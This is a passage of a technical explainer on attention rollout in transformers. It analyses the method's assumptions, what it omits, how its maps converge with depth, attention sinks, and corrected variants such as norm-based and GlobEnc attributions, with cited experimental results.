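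This result is a problem for the theory behind rollout. Multiplying only layers 7 to 12 is the same as setting α, the share given to attention, to 0 in the first six layers and leaving it at ½ in the rest. The map then treats each vector entering layer 7 as if it still represented only its own patch, which is the assumption rollout was meant to avoid. In the earlier three-token example, leaving out layer 1 would put b back at zero. If the shortened product ranks patches better, the attention matrices of the early layers must be a poor record of how information moved there, at least in these models.

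Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word classifier, the bandwidth experiments measure usefulness for the task rather than faithfulness. DeiT-Tiny produces the map, but a different model classifies the selected patches. In one of the 2024 examples, DeiT-Tiny mistook a white shark for a hammerhead, but DeiT-Base identified the animal correctly from the patches DeiT-Tiny had selected. Those patches are useful for saving bandwidth, but they don't explain DeiT-Tiny's mistake.

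### When it helps to combine layers

Rollout is most likely to help when the last layer's attention is nearly uniform or falls on tokens that already contain information from other tokens, as in the agreement model. It is less likely to help when some layers contribute mostly noise, because rollout gives every layer the same α.

Which layers contribute mostly noise depends on the model, so a range of layers that works for one model may not suit another. The first layer was the most informative in Abnar and Zuidema's text encoder, while the early layers of DeiT-Tiny were the ones worth discarding.

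Rollout's advantage with few patches does not appear in every image model. Poolpol and colleagues scored the first 30 per cent of patches separately, because a better ranking of the most important regions should show there. On insertion, rollout and last-layer attention both scored 0.155, against 0.126 for a random order. On deletion, where lower is better, last-layer attention scored slightly better than rollout, at 0.138 against 0.144, but the confidence intervals overlapped. For a new model, it is therefore worth testing last-layer attention, rollout over all layers and rollout over a few ranges of layers on the model's own predictions, and choosing between them on images that are not used for the final score.

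## What does rollout leave out of the model's computation?

Rollout treats each layer as a weighted average of token vectors, but an actual layer also transforms the vectors it mixes. Comparing the two formulas shows the conditions a model would have to meet for rollout to describe it correctly.

### When rollout would be exact

Let the rows of $X$ be the token vectors that enter a layer, and let $A_h$ be the attention matrix of head $h$. One can join the head's value matrix and output projection into a single matrix $M_h$, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does. The attention block with its residual connection then computes

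$$X + \sum_h A_h X M_h$$

As Rola notes, this leaves out normalisation and the bias terms, which add the same vector to every token. $A_h$ determines how much each token draws on the others, and $M_h$ determines what information it takes from them.

Rollout replaces this expression with $\tfrac12(I+\bar A)X$. The ½ only rescales the result, so the question is when

$$X + \sum_h A_h X M_h = c\,(X + \bar A X)$$

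holds for some constant $c$, whatever the input and the attention matrices are. Suppose one head's attention changes from $A_h$ to $A_h'$ and everything else stays fixed. The left side changes by $(A_h' - A_h)XM_h$ and the right side by $\tfrac{c}{H}(A_h' - A_h)X$, where $H$ is the number of heads. These are equal for every possible change only if $M_h = \tfrac{c}{H}I$. Substituting that into the equation leaves $X = cX$, so $c = 1$ and

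$$M_h = \tfrac{1}{H}\,I \quad \text{for every head}$$

Rollout would match a layer's computation only if every head copied each token's whole vector and shrank it by the same factor. The layer would also need to have no normalisation and no MLP.

No standard multi-head transformer can meet the condition on $M_h$. In ViT-B/16, token vectors have 768 numbers and value vectors have 64, so $M_h$ can pass on at most 64 independent directions, whereas the identity matrix preserves all 768. But if all heads had the same attention matrix, the matrices $M_h$ would only need to add up to the identity, which they could do if each head copied a different 64 directions. Averaging the heads therefore causes less error when they attend to similar tokens.

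Rollout reports only each token's share of the contribution, so the shares could be right even if the heads rotated the vectors, provided that every token's transformed vector had the same length, contributions never cancelled, and the attention output was as large as the residual. Trained models don't satisfy these conditions.

### What each omission does to the map

Rollout's first error is to ignore how much $M_h$ scales a token's vector. If $M_h$ shrinks the vector almost to nothing, the head contributes almost nothing from that token, even with an attention weight of 0.9. *CONDUIT* (2026), a paper on reusing stored keys and values in vision-language models, cites research that attributes some attention sinks to "no-op" heads. Such a head leaves the token it updates nearly unchanged by putting its weight on a token that contributes little. If that weight is 0.9, rollout still credits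 the sink with 0.9 and passes that credit to the tokens the sink attended to in earlier layers.

Multiplying across layers adds another error. Rollout weights the path from token b through token a to CLS by the product of two attention weights, but the model also multiplies b's vector by the first head's $M$ and then by the second head's. If the second $M$ maps the first one's output to zero, b contributes nothing to CLS along that path, however large the two weights are.

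A token can also affect a prediction by changing where other tokens attend. Rollout takes the attention weights as given, so it misses this influence. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on sequences such as "John Mary John", in which the answer is the name that occurs only once. One model had two layers with a single head each. Its second layer used information from the first mainly to compute queries and keys, which determine where it attends. Rollout would multiply the two layers' weights as if the first layer mainly supplied content for the second to copy.

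Normalisation divides each token's vector by its own standard deviation, so it rescales each token by a different amount. In models that normalise before attention, the heads read the rescaled vectors, but their output is added to the original ones. If the original vectors grow from layer to layer, the attention output becomes a smaller part of that sum, even though the attention weights still add up to one.

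Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, applied a gradient-weighted relative of rollout to Swin, a vision transformer that merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper. The method put all the attention in the corners of the image, where the token vectors had unusually high variance. Dividing each column of the attention matrix by its token's standard deviation moved the map onto the object. The positive perturbation score, where lower is better, fell from 43.17 to 37.83 on Swin but only from 17.32 to 17.10 on ViT. Nguyen and colleagues also rescaled each attention matrix before adding the identity, which changes the balance between attention and the residual, so dividing by the standard deviation may not account for the whole gain.

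Rollout leaves out the MLP, which moves nothing between tokens but can change how much each input token matters. Suppose nine tenths of a token's vector comes from input token *a* and one tenth from input token *b*, and the MLP responds only to the feature that *b* supplied. Most of what the MLP adds then depends on *b*, but rollout keeps the shares at 0.9 and 0.1. An MLP can also respond to a combination, such as "not" with "good", whose effect can't be described well by dividing it into separate shares.

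### Two heads that disagree

Whether a head raises or lowers a class score matters as much as the size of the change. For example, a one-layer model might score the class "singular" for the input "the key to the cabinets". Head 1 attends only to "key" and raises the score by 2, while head 2 attends only to "cabinets" and lowers it by 2. In a second version of the model, head 2 still attends only to "cabinets" but doesn't change the score.

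| Version | Effect of a | Effect of b | Total | Head average for a and b | Rollout for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 opposes | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Head 2 adds nothing | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The maps are identical because both versions have the same attention matrices. The versions differ only in $M_2$, which neither method uses. Taking the maximum over heads instead of the mean doesn't help, since each token then gets a weight of 1 in both versions.

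Adhikari's simplest successful model, which resembles the first version, had one layer, two heads, no normalisation and no MLP. It answered all 60 possible sequences correctly. The first head attended to the first two names, and its output pointed mostly in the direction of their sum, which supports both answers. The second head attended to the name that occurs once and to the repeated name at the end, and its output pointed mostly towards the correct name minus the wrong one. When the model added the two outputs, support for the wrong name roughly cancelled. Adhikari cautions that the split between the heads wasn't perfectly clean.

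If each head divides its attention evenly between the two names it attends to in "John Mary John", the head average gives Mary 0.5 and each mention of John 0.25, so John also totals 0.5. Adhikari also trained a single-head version, which attended about equally to both names and gave each a probability of about one half. Attention summed by name would therefore be tied in both models, although the multi-head model always answers correctly and the single-head model can only guess.

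Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what the missing factor is for a one-layer text classifier with $K$ heads. They compared attention with LIME. For long texts, LIME's score for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\Big(\alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \tilde\alpha_t^{(i)}\tilde v_t^{(i)}\Big)$$

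Here $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is the weight that head $i$ gives the word, $v_t^{(i)}$ is the word's value vector, and $w_i$ turns the head's output into a class score. The symbols with a tilde are the same quantities for the "unknown" token that replaces the word. Head-averaged attention keeps only the $\alpha$. When $w_i v_t^{(i)}$ is negative, a larger weight lowers the score further, and when $w_i v_t^{(i)}$ is zero, the weight has no effect on the score.

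In one of Lopardo and colleagues' example reviews, head-averaged attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but LIME and the gradient methods did not. The classifier has no residual connection, normalisation or MLP, so the fact that head-averaged attention omits the value vectors and classifier weights is enough to cause such disagreements.

### Why the map is the same for every class

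Whether a token's contribution is positive or negative depends on the class. If "cabinets" lowers the score of "singular" by 2, it may raise the score of "plural" by the same amount. Computing a signed contribution therefore requires the classifier's weights for a particular class. Rollout never uses these weights, so its maps are unsigned and identical for every class.

Rollout also adds up contributions that should cancel, because it ignores their signs. Suppose a token reaches CLS by two paths, each with a weight of 0.2, and one raises the class score by as much as the other lowers it. The token's net effect is zero, but rollout gives it a weight of 0.4. Chefer and colleagues raised this objection and observed that rollout often emphasises irrelevant tokens.

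### Checking the sign

The faithfulness violation test by Liu and colleagues hides the top-scored token and checks whether the model's confidence changes in the direction that the score's sign implies. Rollout's scores are never negative, so rollout fails the test whenever hiding its top-ranked token makes the model more confident. To reduce the influence of any one way of hiding a token, Liu and colleagues averaged the results of deleting it, setting the attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

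The failure rates given earlier for raw attention cover some models that aren't transformers. Liu and colleagues tested rollout on VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images.

| Explanation | Violations on transformers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8 |
| Last-layer attention | 45.4 |
| Rollout | 43.4 |
| Input multiplied by its gradient | 50.1 |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient, all layers | 21.2 |

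Hiding the token that rollout ranked highest raised the model's confidence in more than two cases out of five, only slightly less often than hiding the token that random scores ranked highest. Rollout did a little better than last-layer attention on this test but worse on all four standard measures in the same experiments. On sufficiency, it was level with random scores (0.190 against 0.189). The fourth row shows that a method that gives its scores signs can still get the signs wrong.

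The test is limited because it looks at one token per input and counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one. A defender of rollout could also reasonably say that a high score only means a token is important, whether it counts for or against the predicted class. But anyone who accepts this can't treat the brightest region as evidence for that class.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention largely to its lack of negative values. Their own follow-up experiment suggests that this is only part of the cause. They multiplied attention by the full gradient, by its sign alone, and by its size alone:

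| Violations (%) | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Like raw attention, the version that uses only the size of the gradient has no negative scores, yet it fails far less often. Raw attention must therefore often have ranked the wrong token first, and choosing a better one removed many violations even without the gradient's sign.

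Gradient size alone doesn't separate one class from another. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) corrected attention with absolute gradients and found that the resulting maps could not distinguish "tusker" from "snail". The paper also notes that gradient-based methods usually discard the negative part, a practice carried over from earlier methods. Maps made this way can differ between classes, but they don't show which regions count against the chosen class.

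### How much of itself a token keeps

Rollout assigns half of every update to the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested this assumption on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar text encoder. They split each token's vector after the attention block exactly into a part that came from the token itself and a part that came from other tokens. They then measured the length of each part and calculated a mixing ratio,

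$$r = \frac{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{from the token itself} \rVert}$$

The table gives its mean on 992 passages from Wikipedia as the calculation takes in more of the block.

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and transformed value vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
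| Weights and a residual fixed at ½, as in rollout | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, value vectors and actual residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same with normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

By this measure, other tokens supplied less than half as much as rollout assumes. The residual connection carried much longer vectors than the heads produced, and normalisation reduced the heads' share further. To reproduce BERT's 18.8 per cent, rollout would need an α of about 0.19 instead of 0.5. Over twelve layers, the average path would then pass through attention about 2.3 times instead of six. The share that a token keeps through the residual connections alone would be about 8 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent.

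No single α would fit all tokens, though. In BERT-base the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent, and masked words took in relatively more from their context in the middle and later layers. The mean ratio also varied with model size: it was 37 per cent in BERT-tiny and 15 per cent in BERT-large. Kobayashi and colleagues did not include the MLP and studied only text encoders.

The gradient measurements by Brunner and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They found that a typical token's own input accounted for only 30.6 per cent of its vector after BERT's first layer, which suggests more mixing than rollout assumes. Part of the difference arises because Kobayashi and colleagues added the other tokens' contributions together before measuring the length of the sum, so contributions in different directions partly cancelled. Brunner and colleagues measured each token's contribution separately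 and then added the sizes.

Suppose a token contributes a vector of length 1 to itself, and 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.04, all at right angles to one another. The lengths of the other tokens' vectors add up to 2.28, which gives the token a 30 per cent share. The sum of those vectors has a length of only $0.04\sqrt{57} \approx 0.30$, which gives it a 77 per cent share. Rollout adds up shares token by token, as in the first calculation. The gradients also included the effects of the MLP and each token's effect on the attention weights. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a fixed ½, but it doesn't show whether ½ is too high or too low.

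DINOv2 vision transformers multiply the output of each attention block by a learned scale before adding it to the residual. Each channel, or position in the token vector, has its own scale. If the heads' output would otherwise match the residual in size, a scale of 1 gives attention a share of ½ in that channel, and a scale of 0.1 gives it a share of about 0.09. The same token can therefore be mostly context in one channel and mostly itself in another. Rola points out that the residual weight in these models is therefore not literally ½. Other transformers can achieve the same effect by learning larger or smaller matrices $M_h$.

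### Rollout as a record of routing

Defenders of rollout can reply that it is meant to describe only how attention routes information, not the rest of the model. Abnar and Zuidema called their scores a "diagnostic tool for visualization and debugging", said that they averaged the heads for simplicity, and urged caution because of the many simplifying assumptions. They wanted a method that needs only attention weights and works on any model that has them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* goes further and rejects any reading of rollout as a causal explanation or a faithful attribution. It argues that attention merits separate study because it is the component that governs exchange between tokens. Its rollout profiles differed between trained and untrained networks, so they reflect something about the trained model.

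The defence is sound for that narrower purpose, but it only partly applies to the original paper. Abnar and Zuidema also presented their scores as "better approximations of how input tokens contribute to a predicted output" than raw attention. They compared these scores with the effect of blanking out words and used them to explain a wrong prediction. These are claims about the prediction, which depends on everything rollout omits.

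Even as a description of routing, rollout needs more than the attention weights, which record only where each head attended. It also assumes that a weight is the proportion of a token's content that moves, that all heads move equal amounts, and that the residual connection moves as much as all the heads together. These are assumptions about the vectors, and the measurements on BERT show that the last one can be far off. Rola's results give another reason for caution. Rollout of the largest DINOv2 model he tested implies that its tokens end up almost interchangeable, although the model's features are good enough to label individual pixels.

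Without these assumptions, a rollout map shows only which tokens have some path to the output. In an encoder, every token has such a path, because softmax weights are never exactly zero.

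## Why does rollout lose detail in deep models and favour a few token positions?

In every layer of an encoder, any two tokens attend to some of the same tokens. Rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices together, so this overlap grows with depth. With enough layers, the rollout map for the CLS token becomes almost the same as the map for any other token, and a token that attracts extra attention in every layer can end up with most of the weight.

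### Why the rows grow alike

One can build the rollout matrix a layer at a time, starting at the input:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \hat A^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}$$

Each row of $\hat A^{(\ell)}$ sums to one, so each row of the new matrix is a weighted average of the old matrix's rows. An extra layer can therefore bring the rows closer together, but no two new rows can be further apart than the two most different old rows.

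The Dobrushin coefficient measures that largest difference. For a matrix $P$ whose rows sum to one,

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}| = 1 - \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min(P_{ij}, P_{kj})$$

The coefficient is 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens, and 0 if all rows are equal. In the three-token example, the first layer's mixed rows for CLS and b are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.1, 0.9). Their overlap is 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the smallest of any pair, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

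The coefficient of a product of two matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, $\kappa(PQ) \le \kappa(P)\,\kappa(Q)$. Where two rows of $P$ overlap, they give equal weight to the same rows of $Q$, which adds the same amount to the corresponding rows of $PQ$. Only the remaining weight, at most $\kappa(P)$, can make those rows of $PQ$ differ. That weight goes to averages of $Q$'s rows, which differ by at most $\kappa(Q)$.

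In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua applied this classical theory to rollout. They showed that mixing a layer's attention matrix with the identity gives a coefficient of at most $\tfrac12(1+\kappa(\bar A))$. For $n$ tokens it is also at least $(n-2)/(2(n-1))$, which is close to ½ when there are many tokens. Over $L$ layers, the upper limit becomes

$$\kappa(R) \le 2^{-L} \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(1 + \kappa(\bar A^{(\ell)})\big)$$

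The coefficient falls to zero with depth if the attention coefficients all stay below some fixed value less than 1, but not if they approach 1 quickly enough in later layers, so this limit doesn't guarantee convergence to zero.

Their main theorem describes what a small coefficient means. Let $v$ be the average of the rows of $R$. Then every row satisfies

$$\sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \le \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R)$$

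So when the coefficient is small, all tokens have nearly the same rollout map, the shared profile $v$. This profile can be uneven, because the coefficient is zero not only when every row spreads its weight evenly over all tokens but also when every row puts all its weight on the first token. Depth can therefore remove the differences between the tokens' maps and still leave bright and dark areas in them. A reader who sees only the CLS row can't tell whether its bright areas are specific to CLS.

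### Predicting age from blood measurements

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic variables, with three random seeds at each depth. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test set before computing the coefficient. The table lists four of these depths alongside $2^{-L}$, the share of weight that a variable keeps through the residual connections alone.

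| Layers | Coefficient of averaged rollout | $2^{-L}$ | Variance in age explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000 while prediction accuracy hardly changed. Rollout's fixed weight of ½ accounts for most of the fall. If all the variables in a layer distributed their attention identically, the rows would differ only in the residual share, and the coefficient would be exactly $2^{-L}$. The measured values were only 1.4 to 1.8 times this value across all the depths tested. Averaging over people may also have contributed, because it removes differences that vary from person to person.

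The shared profile was fairly flat but not uniform. Making it uniform would require moving about 7 to 8 per cent of its weight from some variables to others, compared with 1 per cent in untrained networks. This difference doesn't show that the highest-ranked variables mattered to the predictions.

Biccari and colleagues compared the profile with an approximation to SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values. On average, the two rankings shared 50 to 78 per cent of their top six variables, depending on depth. Two random rankings of 72 variables would share about 8 per cent. Over all 72 variables, however, the rank correlation was close to zero at every depth.

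Random variation in training doesn't easily explain this disagreement, because rollout rankings from different seeds correlated with one another at about 0.65 to 0.80. Rollout and SHAP seem to order most of the variables by different properties. SHAP only estimates importance, so the result doesn't show which ranking is closer to what the model used. The evidence comes from a single group of patients, and on a second, synthetic dataset with 18 variables, agreement was moderate at several depths.

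### Why DINOv2 keeps its patches distinct

Rola measured the same coefficient in DINOv2, a family of image encoders trained without labels, on 512 photographs. He excluded special tokens such as CLS from the matrices, so the results reflect differences between image patches.

| Model | Layers | Coefficient of rollout averaged over images | Mean upper bound for a single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
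| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.065 |

Averaging over images can only lower the coefficient. Two patches may attend to different objects in each photograph, but the objects' positions vary between photographs, so the differences partly disappear from the average. The mean coefficient for individual images therefore lies between the two values in each row. For DINOv2-L, even the upper value means that any two patches typically share more than nine tenths of their rollout weight. For the two smaller models, the range is too wide to say how much detail individual maps lose.

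Factors other than depth clearly matter too. The averaged coefficient of DINOv2-S at 12 layers is more than a hundred times that of the 11-layer age-prediction model. The patches in DINOv2 attend to more varied sources. In DINOv2-B, before mixing with the identity matrix, the typical coefficient of a single image's attention matrix ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 across layers.

Rola's main result is that Biccari and colleagues' upper limit for one layer is exact if, among the pairs of tokens whose attention rows differ most, there is one in which each token attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. The condition fails completely when two tokens attend only to each other. Their attention rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the coefficient is 1, but mixing in the identity matrix turns both rows into (½, ½), and one layer of rollout removes the entire difference.

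Among image patches, the condition held in 24,566 of 24,576 image-layer pairs in the three DINOv2 models, compared with 24 to 30 per cent of random matrices. It held in only 64 per cent of pairs in ViT-B/16. For DINOv2, a tighter limit for each layer would therefore hardly narrow the range in the table. Most of the uncertainty comes from multiplying the layers' coefficients, which usually overstates the coefficient of the product.

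The patch vectors in DINOv2-L are distinct enough to label individual pixels, yet rollout makes the patches look almost interchangeable. Rola attributes this mismatch to the parts of the model that rollout omits and to the fixed weight it gives residual connections.

To see the effect of that weight, suppose a feature has the value 3 in one patch and 1 in another, and attention supplies the value 2 to both. The model adds the new value to the old ones and gets 5 and 3, so the patches still differ by 2. Rollout averages the old and new values and gets 2.5 and 1.5, so the difference halves. After 24 such layers, the difference would be about 0.0000001 with rollout's averaging, but still 2 with the model's addition. Normalisation would rescale the values, but it doesn't average patches together.

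Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), whom Rola cites, proved that a network made only of attention loses the differences between its tokens extremely quickly, and that residual connections and MLPs prevent this. Nearly equal rows in a rollout matrix are therefore not evidence that the model itself has lost those differences.

### How attention sinks enter the map

The shared profile often peaks at an attention sink, a token that many others attend to regardless of its content. Sinks can form because a token's attention weights must sum to one even when the other tokens have no more useful information for it, so some token must receive the spare weight.

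In BERT, the main attention sink is the separator token. Rola reports that Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that this token receives more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Rollout counts all of this attention, although Brunner and colleagues' results suggest that most of it has no effect on the heads' output.

Whether multiplication makes a sink more prominent depends on where the sink itself attends. Suppose that in every layer each other token gives the sink a share $s$ of its attention, and the sink gives a share $g$ of its own attention to other tokens. In the random-walk picture of rollout, the walk moves to the sink with probability $s/2$ per layer and leaves it with probability $g/2$. Over many layers, the sink's share of the map approaches

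$$\frac{s}{s+g}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $g = 0.1$, the sink's share is 0.82 after 12 layers and approaches 0.83 as layers are added. If the sink instead gives all its attention to other tokens ($g = 1$), its share settles at 0.33, which is less than it receives in any single layer. Rollout amplifies a sink only if the sink attends to itself more than the other tokens attend to it.

In image models, ordinary patches can become sinks. Darcet and colleagues observed in 2024 that vision transformers reuse a few patch tokens to store information about the whole image. They added registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, to store this information instead. Without registers, a patch can be bright in a rollout map for reasons that have little to do with what it shows. If the model has registers, one can drop their columns from the finished map, as one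 does with CLS, but paths that pass through a register still contribute to the patches' scores.

Registers can have very different attention patterns from patches. Rola found that at about half of the layers in each DINOv2 model, the largest difference between attention rows involved a single register or the CLS token. Leaving that token out lowered the coefficient of the layer's image-averaged attention by up to 0.16. When the token was a register, it was usually the same one, so the four registers don't contribute equally to mixing information.

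Rollout can limit the influence of sinks by giving less weight to the heads that use them. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) describes a version of rollout for language models that also process video. This version weights each head by how strongly that head attends to visual tokens, which should reduce the influence of heads that put most of their weight on a text token.

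### Six language models, two sentences

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows rollout maps for two texts in BERT, RoBERTa, Electra, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In all six models, the weight is concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, such as Llama's beginning-of-text marker, and the maps for the two texts look much the same.

To find the cause, they grouped rollout's paths by what they call order, the number of times a path passes through attention. First-order attention uses attention in one layer and the residual connection in all the others. Averaged over the possible layers, it is the mean of the attention matrices over heads and layers. The first-order maps had the weakest sinks and differed most clearly between texts, while the second-order maps already had stronger sinks.

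These low-order paths contribute almost nothing to a deep model's rollout. Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B have 28 layers, so there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to choose the layers in which a path uses attention, and rollout weights them all equally. Only 3,682 of them use attention one, two or three times, so they supply about 0.001 per cent of the map. Paths that use attention between 10 and 18 times supply about nine tenths of it.

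Liang and colleagues tested how much information each map contains about a sentence by training a network to work out the sentence's grammar from the map alone. The table gives the percentage of words the network linked to the correct grammatical head (a subject's head, for example, is its verb).

| Map | BERT-base | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 46.2 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 53.8 |
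| First order | 81.3 | 63.6 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Second order | 72.9 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| Third order | 66.4 | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |

The plain average over heads and layers did best in every column, and rollout did worst in every model except Llama. The average's advantage over rollout can't come only from the sinks' high weights, because Liang and colleagues set unusually large weights to zero before training the network. Multiplying attention matrices across layers must also have blurred the rest of rollout's map. However, the test measures information about grammar, and a map could contain that information without showing which words affected a prediction.

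Rollout maps still differ somewhat between sentences. In another test, an image classifier learned to recognise 1,000 sentences from the maps of four models and was then tested on maps of the same sentences from a model it had not seen. When that model was Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified 27.9 per cent of the sentences from rollout and 76.5 per cent from third-order attention, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Rollout's low score may partly reflect differences between the models rather than similarity between the maps of different sentences. Large weights were again set to zero, so the classifier could use faint differences that a person looking at the original heat map would probably miss.

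### The first token in a decoder

A causal mask makes the first token a perfect sink. That token can attend only to itself, so $g$ is zero and it keeps all the weight it receives.

Suppose token 2 splits its attention equally between tokens 1 and 2 in every layer. Its attention row is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.25, 0.75) when mixed with the identity. Token 2 therefore keeps three quarters of its remaining weight at each layer, and token 1 keeps everything it has gained. After $L$ layers, token 2's rollout row is

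$$(1 - 0.75^L,\ \ 0.75^L)$$

Token 1 has 97 per cent of the rollout weight after 12 layers and 99.97 per cent after 28, even though token 2 attended no more to token 1 than to itself in any layer. The result would be the same whatever the two tokens were.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for attention without residual connections. If the query and key matrices stay bounded and the value matrices don't make the token vectors grow without limit, each token's weight converges exponentially on the first token as the number of layers grows. This happens because softmax gives every permitted connection some weight, so every later token gives some weight to the first, directly or through other tokens. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. If all tokens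 can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the weight converges on the whole prefix.

To correct for this bias in decoders, Abnar and Zuidema recommended first normalising "based on the receptive field of attention", meaning the positions a token can attend to, but they gave no formula and did not test the idea. They may have meant dividing each token's weight by the number of positions that can attend to it. In the two-token example, both positions can attend to token 1 but only one can attend to token 2, so the weights (0.5, 0.5) become (0.25, 0.5), or (⅓, ⅔) after rescaling. Token 1 still has 89 per cent of the rollout after 12 layers, because any weight that reaches it stays there.

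Another way to read the finished map is to compare it with the rollout of a model that attends equally to every permitted token. In this example, the two maps would be identical, so the comparison would remove the bias and neither token would stand out. In a deep model, however, it would mean dividing one very small share by another for most of the later tokens.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, changed the residual weight instead. They gave attention a share $\lambda_t$ in layer $t$ and extended Wu and colleagues' theorem to include residual connections. Under similar assumptions about bounded matrices, all the weight goes to the first token as depth goes to infinity if the sum of the shares $\lambda_t$ is infinite, but not if the sum is finite. Rollout gives attention a constant share of ½, which makes the sum infinite,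 so adding the identity matrix delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

In real models, which have a finite number of layers, the size of the shares matters more than the limit. Lowering attention's share from 0.5 to 0.19 in the two-token example reduces token 1's weight after 12 layers from 97 to 70 per cent. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements on BERT suggest the lower value. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated each layer's share from the residual and attention branch vectors during a forward pass. They then compared the resulting rollout with each position's influence on the output, measured with gradients and by blanking out tokens.

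Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average Wasserstein distance between rollout and measured influence was 0.09 with the estimated shares, against 0.62 for attention without residual connections. This distance depends on how much weight must be moved along the text, and how far, to make the two profiles match. Rollout with a fixed share of ½ was about as far from measured influence as attention alone.

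Rollout's emphasis on early tokens is partly accurate. The corrected profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end of the text than in the middle. This fits earlier findings that language models make less use of information in the middle of a long text. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the early peak to the causal mask, and the late peak to the residual connections and to position encodings that favour recent tokens. Ordinary rollout exaggerates the early peak and does not show the late one.

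For models with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, their version also includes the value and output projections, so the estimated shares may not explain all of the improvement. They also averaged the profiles over many texts, so a method could closely match the average influence of each position and still rank the words of a particular sentence wrongly.

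## Do corrected attention maps explain predictions better than plain rollout?

Most corrected attention maps score better than plain rollout, some by a wide margin. Corrected maps still multiply across layers as rollout does, but they replace the attention weights with quantities that reflect more of what each layer does. The gain depends on what the correction adds and how researchers measure success, and adding one missing component does not always improve the map.

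### Weighting attention by vector length

The simplest correction takes account of the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), an earlier paper by Kobayashi and colleagues, scores a token by the length of the vector it contributes instead of by its attention weight:

$$z_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\, W_h v^{(h)}_j, \qquad N_{ij} = \lVert z_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert$$

The vector $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ is everything that token $i$ receives from token $j$ through the heads of one layer. With a single head, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a projected value vector of length 0.1 scores 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower weight. According to *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), which applies the method to speech, in practice a model may give a high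 weight to a token with a short vector, particularly if the token is a frequent and uninformative word.

Vector lengths can also distinguish the two models of "the key to the cabinets" that had identical attention maps. If "cabinets" lowers the score of "singular" by 2, its vector is as long as the one for "key", and if it adds nothing, its vector has length zero. But a length has no sign, so it can't show that "cabinets" lowers the score rather than raising it.

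### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the vector lengths to most of the layer. They used a way of splitting normalisation that Kobayashi and colleagues had worked out. Normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each number by a learned scale $\gamma$. If every part of a token's vector is divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the whole vector, the normalised parts add up to the normalised whole, apart from a constant bias. GlobEnc applies this step twice, once for each normalisation in the layer:

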